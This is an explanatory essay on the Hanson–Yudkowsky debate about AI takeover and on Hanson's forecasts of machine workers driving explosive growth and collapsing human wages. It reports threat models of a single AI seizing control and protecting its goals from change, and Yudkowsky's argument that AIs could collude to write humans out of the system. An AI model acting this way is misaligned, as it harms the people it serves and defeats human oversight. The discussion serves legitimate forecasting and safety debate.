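# Gradualist AI Forecasts That Still Predicted the End of Human Dominance

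## What was the 2008 debate about, and who took part?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 about how machines would overtake human intelligence, and especially whether a single artificial intelligence (AI) project might improve so quickly that it could take over the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this very unlikely, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought it likely enough to plan for. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected most of their posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

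Hanson still expected machine minds to do most of the world's work, outnumber people and drive down wages, leaving humans as a small minority living on what they owned. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already told readers who did not want to become heavily copied software to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". This is consistent with his doubt that one AI project would outgrow all the others, since machines in general could outgrow humans without any single project outgrowing the rest.

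### The two debaters

Hanson worked in computing before he moved to economics. By 1994 he had spent nine years on AI research, which he gave as his reason for suspecting that designing a mind from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks. In the 2008 posts he wrote that he relied most on ideas from the study of economic growth, because researchers had already tried them out on many different events.

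Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main concern was how to build what he called Friendly AI, a machine whose goals stay good for people even after it has rewritten itself many times. He distrusted trend lines because those based on the work of human engineers might not hold once the engineers are machines. Moore's law, the tendency of computing power per dollar to double every couple of years, depends on engineers who think at human speed.

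The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found this difference in method the most striking thing about the pair. Hanson extends past trends, while Yudkowsky deduces things nobody has seen yet from explanations of how things work. Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky through most of the book, though he did not claim to know who was right. He thought Hanson's history of growth, with only three big jumps, was too small a data set to be convincing.

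On 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that someone should be working on how to make it friendly.

### The exchange and its texts

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where they had a preliminary exchange in June 2008. The main debate began on 12 November, when Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, which stood in for the AI project that worried Yudkowsky. UberTool owns tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By the middle of December the debate included more than fifty posts.

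They met again in person on 29 June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) reproduces Hanson's account of the vote, in which the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain ground in such debates. The 2013 book includes a transcript of the debate, a summary of the whole dispute by Kaj Sotala, and a later technical report by Yudkowsky.

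Hanson's forecasts run through four main texts:

- 1994, *If Uploads Come First*: an essay on an economy of copied human brains, in which wages fall while total wealth rises.
- 1998, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*: a paper that puts computer-based workers into a simple mathematical model of growth. Hanson later called it "an early but crude attempt".
- 2008, the debate with Yudkowsky: Hanson's case against a takeover by one project, together with his account of what he expected to happen instead.
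- 2016, *The Age of Em*: a book-length description of the copied-brain economy.

### A local intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better than them at designing machines, so it could build a smarter successor, which could do the same. The debaters called a fast explosion of this kind "foom".

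Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would be "local". At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines deep new insights of its own with published research, and its AI becomes able to improve its own program. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, and it soon outcompetes the rest of the world combined. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later definition, which has the same elements: one AI system with a small supporting team, resources that are "tiny on a global scale", and a big innovation in the software's basic design.

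Locality is the degree to which gains in AI stay inside one project instead of spreading through the economy. Hanson expected little locality. He asked readers to imagine a large community of developers who have paying customers, follow common standards and share most of their components. He thought the AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to see how one firm would get far ahead of the others.

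A gradualist expects progress to come in this way, through many small and widely shared improvements. The label describes where the gains come from and who gets them, not how many years the change takes. Hanson, for example, was a gradualist who thought that the world economy might pass into an entirely new kind of growth within a few years.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed, though less sharply, about which technology would arrive first. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand, while Hanson expected emulations, which are software that reproduces the behaviour of a particular human brain. Hanson called them uploads in 1994 and bots in a post of 22 November 2008. In the comments under that post he suggested "ems", Yudkowsky accepted it, and the name remained in use.

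In 1994, Hanson described what it would take to make a computer emulation of a person's brain. Researchers would need a model of the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) good enough to predict how each unit's state changes as others act on it. They would also need a way to take apart a real brain and record every unit, its current state and its connections, and a computer powerful enough to run all the unit models together. If those models are good enough, the whole should respond to a given input much as the original person would have.

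This would not require understanding how the brain thinks. Hanson compared it to moving a program to a new type of computer, which an engineer who knows the programming language can do without understanding the program. The model would have to be accurate, though, because one that got the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad. Even a perfect model would probably go mad without a connection to the world, but crude eyes and fingers might be enough for an em to write novels or do mathematics for a living. The scan might well destroy the original brain. Hanson said only that an em would have to act as if it had feelings, and that many people would therefore believe it did.

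Hanson expected ems to take over most work and most wages to fall, because software is easy to copy and an adult em needs no upbringing or schooling.

On 22 November 2008, two guest contributors to the blog accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument but argued that the gains from ems need not spread widely. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run future of AI, argued that the first team to produce an affordable em would no longer depend on hiring. Instead of employing thousands of people, it could run millions of copies of its best engineers, given enough computers. These copies would work on making ems cheaper, which would let the same computers run still more of them. Shulman also expected any major government that understood the situation to seize the project. Hanson replied that a team good at making ems would not automatically be good at making them cheaper, and that anyone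 else with money could invest in the same research.

James Miller, an economist, was more worried about a race. He argued that the American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that both go slowly and take care over safety, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Hanson complained that Miller, like Shulman and Yudkowsky, assumed people would see themselves as fighting a total war.

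At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson conceded that something closer to Yudkowsky's scenario would be possible if computers were already cheap when brain scanning first worked, because the first successful team could then make a great many ems very quickly. He thought this relatively unlikely, but that judgment depends heavily on his guess that computing power would be the last of the necessary technologies to be ready.

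### Four separate questions

In the best-known estimates from the debate, Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent. Both numbers are for that specific combination of speed, winner and technology, and neither estimates whether humans will still be in charge afterwards.

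It helps to separate four questions: how fast the change comes, whether one project captures it, who ends up in control, and whether the result is good for humans.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does change come? | A transition lasting a few years, probably within the next century, after which the economy doubles every week to every month | Fast by human standards once an AI can steadily improve itself: perhaps weeks, perhaps two years |
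| Does one project capture it? | Very unlikely, since ideas leak and firms depend on one another | Likely enough to plan for |
| Who ends up in control? | No single party: ems, their owners and later AIs compete under shared institutions | One AI, with whatever goals it has when it becomes able to protect them from change |
| Is the result good for humans? | Probably acceptable: humans lose their central place but keep enough property to live on | Disastrous by default, and very good if the designers get the AI's goals right |

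Human dominance here means that humans earn most of the income, hold most of the wealth and make the main political decisions. Humans could lose one of these and keep the others, at least for a time. In Hanson's 1994 essay, ordinary people's wages fall, but those who own shares in the firms that lend money to ems can stop working and still get richer every year. Their share of the world's wealth still shrinks, because the em economy grows faster than their wealth does. Hanson also noted that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once a voter can make copies of himself.

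Yudkowsky's fears did not depend entirely on a single AI beating the rest. In a comment of 7 December 2008, he told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. If the machines have no built-in concern for people, he wrote, they could agree among themselves to write the slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and institutions to keep the peace with one another, and would be reluctant to damage those laws and institutions by robbing or killing humans.

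Hanson and Yudkowsky judged the outcome partly by different standards. In 1994 Hanson had argued largely in terms of material welfare. He expected total wealth to rise, which should make it possible to make almost everyone better off, provided that people owned something besides their ability to work. Yudkowsky asked what would be left to value in a future where hardly anyone shares present human values. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would like it to be. As an example of the kind of change he expected, he said that ems might be only mildly upset at dying if other recent copies of them lived on, which did not strike him as terrible.

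## How fast did the gradualist forecast expect change to be?

Hanson expected the change to be very fast. In an article published a few months before the 2008 debate, he forecast that the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling every month or less, within about five years of the first visible sign. This is not much slower than Yudkowsky's estimate of weeks to two years, but Hanson expected many firms to speed up together.

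Hanson had expected an abrupt change since at least 1994. The abstract of *If Uploads Come First* predicts "a sharp transition to an upload-dominated world", and he counted the transition as starting on the day investors begin paying for ems in large numbers. He allowed for delays after that day because he thought employers would need time to absorb so many new workers. Jobs differ, and people learn most of them by working alongside colleagues.

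The 1994 essay has no figures for how fast the economy would then grow. Hanson got those from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) contains the statistical work, and *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) presented the figures to a wide audience, mostly engineers, in IEEE Spectrum.

### Fitting two million years of growth

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly fixed interval. Hanson looked for such periods in estimates of world output going back to prehistory. The economic historian Brad De Long had made such estimates by assuming that consumption per person hardly changed until the last few centuries, so output rose roughly in line with population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points starting around 2 million BC.

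During the hunting era, the population grew from about 10,000 early humans two million years ago to about 4 million people when farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took nearly a quarter of a million years. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy's doubling time settled at about 15 years.

Hanson also had to decide how one mode gives way to the next. He first simply added several exponential curves together. A small, fast-growing economy then exists alongside a large, slow one, and the total speeds up when the fast one becomes the larger of the two. This fitted well only with four curves, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to match to any known period. He preferred a version with three curves, which combines the old economy *x* and the new economy *y* as

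(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the switch more sudden, which suits a new way of life that replaces the old one. A value close to 0 makes it very slow, which suits two ways of life that help each other. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson found this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

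| Growth mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Doubling time, three-curve fit | Speed-up over previous mode, three-curve fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | about 900 years | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 years | about 145-fold |

The first row shows the growth of the largest animal brains over the last 550 million years, rather than economic growth. Hanson included it because he thought it was the relevant trend before humans. Without it, there are only two speed-ups to generalise from.

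### Projecting the next jump

According to the 2008 article, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson wrote that if another such jump happened, the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

That range does not follow from the fifteen-year doubling time in the same article, which gives about three weeks when divided by 250 and three months when divided by 60. The 6.3-year doubling time of the three-curve model fits much better, giving nine to 38 days. Hanson used the 6.3-year figure in his earlier paper because he thought the world was still partway through a slow transition to industry and that growth would speed up further as the transition finished. He then used the three speed-ups in the table to estimate a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

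The extra acceleration has not happened. In the three-curve fit, the industrial mode overtakes the old one in 2020, which implies that world output should by then have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years. Output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to figures in Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Three weeks to three months is therefore the better reading of Hanson's method, though an economy that doubled every three months would still grow 60 times faster than the one he was describing.

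He also used history to estimate how long the transition itself would last. The transition to farming took a few thousand years and the transition to industry took a few centuries, in each case much less time than the old economy needed to double. If the next transition were as gradual, in proportion, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold, which would take twenty doublings, or one about every five weeks on average.

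In a worked example in Hanson's 2000 revision, the first noticeable effect comes in 2041, when the growth rate is 6 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (about 5.0 percent instead of 4.7). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040. The curve is smooth throughout, but a government watching its growth statistics would have only a few years' warning.

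Hanson was less sure when this would start. World output doubled about nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so the next transition would already be overdue if industry lasted about as many doublings as the earlier eras. Animal brains doubled sixteen times, and the same number of doublings under industry would put the transition at about 2075. To check his models, he refitted them using only data up to 1900. The three-curve version gave almost the same industrial doubling time as before, 6.4 years, but it dated the takeover by industry to 2060 and predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, compared with the actual 37-fold. The four-curve version predicted 35-fold growth. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

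Even the growth rates depend heavily on the choice of model. With four curves instead of three, two of the past speed-ups are much smaller, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email announcing an early version of the work, Hanson (1998) gave the range as one month to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but would leave people and governments far more time to react than doubling within weeks.

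Hanson's confidence in his forecast varied. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he wrote that the regularity of past transitions allowed "a remarkably precise prediction" of a new growth mode within about seventy years, with a doubling time of seven to sixteen days. But in his abstract for a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode. When the 2008 article came out, Hanson complained on his blog that its opening was too bold. The printed version said that he expected a change more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions, while his last draft had said that one just as dramatic "may follow".

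### Why machine workers, and why everyone at once

Hanson worked out the likely cause mostly by elimination. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them adds little to total output. He thought even advanced nanotechnology would have a small effect, because it would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of American output. Labour is much more important, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages and almost everything people buy takes human time to produce.

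Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would speed up economic growth. Factories could produce new workers far faster than families can raise and educate them, and Hanson thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would also start to fall as quickly as the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. A faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers, making them cheaper still. None of this requires machines that are smarter than humans. In his 1998 model, the economy's doubling time falls to a year or so, or much less.

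Hanson had been more sceptical earlier the same year in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), which argued that a single new technology was unlikely to lead quickly to very fast growth. Most production needs many different inputs, and the one that improves most slowly holds back the rest. If generating electricity became almost free, for example, not much would change in the short term, because customers pay mostly for delivery. To cause explosive growth, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital, and Hanson guessed that the build-up of many technologies might achieve this in about a century and a half.

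Hal Finney (2004), writing on a mailing list for futurists, pointed to this earlier argument when the growth-mode forecast began to circulate. Cheap machine workers would do much to meet Hanson's condition, since nearly every industry uses labour. But his list of possible bottlenecks also included land, raw materials, energy and regulatory approval. All of these would have to keep pace with an economy that doubled every month, and the growth-mode method does not address whether they could.

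Hanson had a separate reason for expecting the whole economy to speed up together. In a system with many parts, improving one part usually improves the whole only slightly, and most small improvements come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. The world economy has more parts and users than anything else people have made, so he expected it to improve more smoothly than any firm or industry within it.

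The historical record is weaker evidence against a single winner than it is for the speed of change. Hanson's figures are world totals, and he interprets a new growth mode as starting in a small sector that grows at its own fast rate until it makes up most of the economy. The totals would look the same whether one firm or a million owned that sector. Past transitions also didn't begin everywhere at once, since Britain produced a very large share of the Industrial Revolution's key inventions with only a small part of the world's population. The case against a single winner therefore depends on whether ideas leak easily between firms and whether firms keep relying on one another, as Hanson expected.

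### How reliable is the history?

Häggström's complaint that three big jumps are too few to be convincing is especially strong here, because the jumps themselves are uncertain. The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on growth before modern times in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and called most of the data "extremely unreliable". He found that the population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long relied on the same book, so Hanson's farming era has the same problem.

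Garfinkel mainly argued against a rival to Hanson's view, which holds that growth has been accelerating continuously for thousands of years. On this view, a larger population comes up with more ideas, which make the economy larger, which leads to still more ideas. The farming and industrial revolutions are bumps on one long curve. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind in his paper and rejected it. Its average error was 10 percent, against 1.7 percent for his three modes, and it predicted infinite output in 2004.

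Roodman built a better version, with random shocks to stand for events like the Black Death. Leaving out the shocks, it has the form

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, the economy grows at a steady rate. If *B* is more than 0, growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger, and output eventually reaches infinity on a particular date. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55 using data since 10,000 BC, which means that an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar relationship. In Roodman's fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take sixteen years. He took this as a sign that the model must stop working at some point, and that growth may become very unstable before then. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up,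 the boom turned into a crash.

Roodman also checked the model against history by fitting it to the data before a given date and simulating what would follow. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high compared with the simulations. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. One would expect these errors if the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, as Hanson thought, and Roodman accepted that growth may come in separate jumps.

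Roodman was less impressed by Hanson's alternative. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, he objected that Hanson's curves depend only on the date, so that, taken literally, the beginnings of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago. Hanson's paper suggests that a new mode may only become possible once the economy reaches a certain size or density, but his equations leave this mechanism out. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added that three separate curves have more adjustable numbers than one, so they should fit better even if the theory is wrong. He also thought they fitted very badly for the period since 1500, which has the best data.

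Garfinkel replied that the data are too poor to settle the question. He leaned towards a break around the Industrial Revolution, partly because most of the economic historians he had read describe one, and partly because fossil fuels and organised science made later growth so different from earlier growth. Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, left both readings open, and noted that if a new growth mode did begin in the past, that would raise the question of whether another could follow.

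This disagreement matters less for Hanson's forecast than it might seem, because both readings leave room for a huge speed-up this century. Garfinkel became less inclined to expect one, but he thought that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice before should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. Most economists are much more cautious. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding cites long-range projections in which growth keeps slowing, and treats Hanson as an outlier in his profession.

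In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* (2021), Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, moved the argument away from prehistory. He calculated that the model gives a 50 percent chance of annual growth reaching 30 percent by 2043, a rate at which the economy would double in a little over two and a half years. He did not take the model at face value, because it assumes that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even as people got richer.

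Machine workers could restore the old link, since a richer economy can build more of them. In his longer report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021), Davidson found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines and other capital can replace human labour very effectively. More capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. This supports Hanson's choice of cause without relying on guesses about the population in 5000 BC, but it does not support a doubling time of weeks in particular.

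## Why would human wages collapse while the economy grew?

Hanson expected human wages to collapse because machines that can do a person's job keep getting cheaper, and no employer will pay a person more than an equally good machine costs. He also expected these machines to make the economy grow much faster, and in 1998 he put both effects into one small model. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, his email announcing the work, Hanson (1998) wrote that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

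### The 1998 model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from the Solow–Swan model, the standard account of how an economy grows by building up equipment. He assumed that output is

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Y is the economy's output, A its general level of technology, L its labour, M its ordinary computers, and K all its other capital, such as factories, roads and people's education. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour gives about 0.25 percent more output. In a competitive market each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, so α is also the share of output that goes to wages.

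Because the inputs multiply one another, more of one makes the others more valuable. Economists call such inputs complements. Ordinary computers complement workers in this model, much as a spreadsheet makes an accountant's time worth more. Hanson's main change was to add machines that can also be substitutes, which do the work instead of the worker. He split labour into two parts,

L = H + U

where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to take a person's job. These machines could be ems or hand-written AIs. They could also be free workers who repay the cost of their own creation, or the property of whoever bought them. When a reader complained that he had assumed slavery, Hanson replied that his results were the same either way.

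The wage depends on what a machine worker costs to own. Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest on the money, and also loses value as newer computers get cheaper. If P is the price of a computer and I is the interest rate, then to be worth buying the computer must earn

(I + yearly rate of fall in P) × P

each year. Suppose that a computer able to do one person's job costs $10,000, that the interest rate is 50 percent (fast-growing economies have high interest rates), and that computer prices are falling at 35 percent a year. The machine must then earn about $8,500 a year. Two years later, when its price has halved, it needs to earn only $4,250.

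While computers are expensive, a machine worker would have to earn more than a human does, so nobody builds one and U is zero. The human wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough for a machine worker to pay for itself, investors keep building them until the wage equals the machine's cost. From then on, human and machine workers earn the same wage, which halves each time the price of computers halves, unless interest rates rise very quickly.

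For his worked example, Hanson chose values he considered conservative. Labour has an exponent of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and ordinary computers 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In steady growth,

growth of Y = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall in P) / (1 − β − γ)

Without machine workers, the numerator is 2.1 percent and the denominator is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machine workers arrive, computers supply labour too, and labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. Falling computer prices then have a much larger effect, which raises the numerator to 10.4 percent. The denominator falls to 0.23 because investors can now build workers, as well as equipment, out of the economy's own output. Growth rises to 45 percent a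 year, and the doubling time falls to 18 months.

The new growth rate depends heavily on the exponents. Hanson's add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 percent, whereas many growth models assume that it doubles output. The new doubling time falls to less than six months if we raise his three exponents by a fifth and assume slower progress in general technology, so that growth before machine workers stays about the same.

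The model is even more sensitive when technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. In this "learning by doing" version, general technology improves with the economy's total past output, and computers get cheaper as people gain experience with them. Hanson set the two learning rates to reproduce the familiar doubling time of 16 years. When he moved slightly less than 0.01 of labour's 0.25 from humans to machines, the doubling time fell to 13 months. When he moved a full 0.01, steady growth was no longer possible, and the economy sped up without limit. Hanson told a correspondent that economists agree less about how to model learning by doing, and he used fixed rates of progress in the rest of the paper so that nobody could blame his dramatic results on an unusual model.

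### Two households over ten years

Two hypothetical households each have an income of $40,000 per person when machine workers arrive. One lives entirely on wages. The other owns a fixed share of the economy's capital, which it divides among more people as the population grows. Hanson's example implies the following incomes.

| Years after machine workers arrive | Income per person, wages only | Income per person, fixed share of capital | Workers, human and machine (start = 1) |
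|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 1 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $96,000 | 5 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $228,000 | 24 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $545,000 | 119 |
| 8 | $2,500 | $1.3 million | 590 |
| 10 | $1,250 | $3.1 million | 2,900 |

Computer prices halve five times in ten years, so wages fall to 1/32 of their starting level. Total output grows 90-fold and the human population by 16 percent, which makes the owners about 78 times richer per head. Wages can fall while output grows because the number of workers, nearly all of them machines, grows 32 times as much as output (last column).

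Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population grows until most people earn only enough to stay alive. Hanson thought this reasoning would apply again once employers could make workers to order. If a machine costs less to run than a person costs to keep alive, wages can fall below what a person needs to live on. After a conversation with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan summed up their shared view at Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. Humans would live well in this scenario because they would own land, capital and machines, while the machines would have only their wages.

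The second household gets rich only if it keeps its share of capital, which the model assumes rather than explains. The household has to reinvest as large a part of its income as other owners do. If it spends all its interest, its capital stays the same size while the economy's grows 90-fold. Its property rights also have to survive. The model determines the wage but not who gets the rest of the output. When a reader took the paper to predict "poverty for all", Hanson replied that his results were consistent with humans getting all the consumption, or with humans getting no more per head than the machines.

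### Why wages could rise for a long time first

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, and over that time average wages have risen enormously. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained how wages could keep rising for a long time and then fall. He pictured all the tasks in the economy as a landscape beside a sea. The high ground is work that humans do much better than machines, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing. The sea covers the tasks that machines do better, and at the shore humans and machines are equally good. The water rises as machines get cheaper or more capable.

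Each advance in automation has two effects on human work. People lose some tasks to machines, but the tasks they still do become more valuable, because they complement the work that machines now do more cheaply. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands in the 1920s, but they raised the pay of machinists and designers. Hanson thought the second effect had been stronger so far.

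This also helps answer a common objection to his model, that AI is a kind of equipment and belongs in K, along with looms and railways, instead of in L. Looms and railways put weavers and wagon drivers out of work, but they complemented most other workers because they needed people to run them and led to new industries that also needed people. The objection holds as long as important work remains that only people can do, but it fails if machines can also do the new jobs.

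A second version of the 1998 model puts the landscape into equations. Each type of job has a number, *a*, which is how many machine workers one human can replace in that job. Hanson lined the jobs up from the lowest *a* to the highest. Machines do every job up to a border, humans do every job beyond it, and

human wage = *a* at the border × machine wage

The machine wage halves every two years, so human wages hold steady only if *a* at the border doubles every two years. This can happen where the land is steep, because people who lose one job move to work at which they are much better than machines. On a wide plateau, the sea covers many jobs while *a* hardly changes, and wages fall with computer prices. Wages must eventually fall if *a* has an upper limit, but they can rise forever if it has none and rises quickly enough.

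In Hanson's example, *a* is three times higher for a job three-quarters of the way up the line than for one a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years. The machine wage falls to a quarter of its old level in that time while *a* triples, so human wages fall by about a quarter, even though output per person more than doubles. Hanson expected an especially wide plateau if the first cheap machine workers were ems, because an em would be about as good as a human at most tasks. His main results stayed the same in a third version, in which education makes people more productive and software does the same for computers.

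*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes what might happen in the United States if AI took over only some human work. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else, including construction workers and electricians. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Compared with a world without AI, wages end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in other jobs. Overall, wages lag behind output, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

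Korinek and colleagues attached no probabilities to their scenarios, and in the mildest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They stopped at 2030 largely because they had not modelled rapid progress in robotics. In Hanson's picture, robots would flood construction sites too, and the electrician's 34 percent gain could then disappear as quickly as it appeared.

### Jobs that stay human

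Machines might never take over some jobs, because customers may want a human to do them. Hanson suggested that people might value the status of being served by a real person. To see how much this would matter, he kept an exponent of 0.05 for jobs that only humans can do, down from 0.25 for all labour. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages eventually rise along with total output.

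If people who get very rich go on spending a twentieth of their income on human service, wages would still fall at first, because everyone who lost an ordinary job would have to move into the remaining human ones. Hanson's equations imply that wages would halve over about two years, then grow by about 30 percent a year and pass their old level in the fifth year. After ten years, the household living on wages would be about five times richer than at the start, rather than 32 times poorer as in the original version. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the rich keep up this spending.

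In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the research on growth, Trammell and Korinek (2023) thought human wages could collapse while the economy grew, but that it was impossible to predict whether they would. Cars replaced horses in nearly all their old uses, yet people still spend a good deal on horses. People might similarly keep paying humans for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services.

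Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, was more doubtful. He accepted that a machine therapist may lack a human touch, but asked whether a patient would insist on a human if the machine was as good as a team of the world's best therapists, never tired and was available at any hour. If enough computing power can make up for that lack, a human therapist can never charge more than the computing power costs. Such jobs might then survive for a long time without their pay growing with the economy.

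### Do wages have to keep falling?

In Hanson's model, wages halve every two years for as long as computer prices do. Later economists mostly agree that full automation would reduce labour's share of income to almost nothing, but they disagree about what would happen to wages. Wages can rise while labour's share falls if the economy grows faster than wages do.

A larger workforce does not by itself reduce wages. Trammell and Korinek compared robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. If doubling all inputs doubles output, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for the extra workers. If the newcomers have different skills, existing workers gain as a group, although some lose.

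Wages can still fall if robots improve so quickly that investors put their money into robots instead of the equipment that human workers use. In one of the review's models,

growth of wages = growth of A − α × growth of robot productivity

where α is now the exponent on equipment and robot productivity is the amount of work that a given sum spent on robots can buy. With α at one-third and Hanson's rates of progress (1 percent a year for general technology, and robots twice as cheap every two years), wages fall to about a third of their starting level in ten years, much less than Hanson's fall to 1/32. The difference comes from interest rates. In the review's model, cheap workers make every factory more profitable, so interest rates rise about elevenfold over the decade, and a robot must earn more relative to its price. Hanson assumed a constant interest rate after the transition, which removes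 this support for wages.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) focuses on which tasks machines can do, rather than assuming that machine workers keep getting cheaper. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task a human can. The paper breaks work down into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computation each one requires. Automation reduces wages by leaving people with fewer tasks, but it also encourages investment, and more equipment makes the remaining tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation advances faster than the stock of equipment grows.

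They simulated four cases:

- When machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, with no end to the supply of harder ones, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year.
- When machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks go.
- When full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- When a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks behind, wages collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough equipment to make workers scarce again.

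In the model, the economy grows by 18 percent a year after full automation, but a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. Under the model's assumptions, that is a little over a third of the original wage. Wages then stay at that level, but if AI also speeds up research, they start to rise again.

A government could avoid the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year case, Korinek and Suh had an imaginary planner start slowing it in year 14. Wages kept growing. The lost output was small at first but eventually reached almost all of what the economy could have produced.

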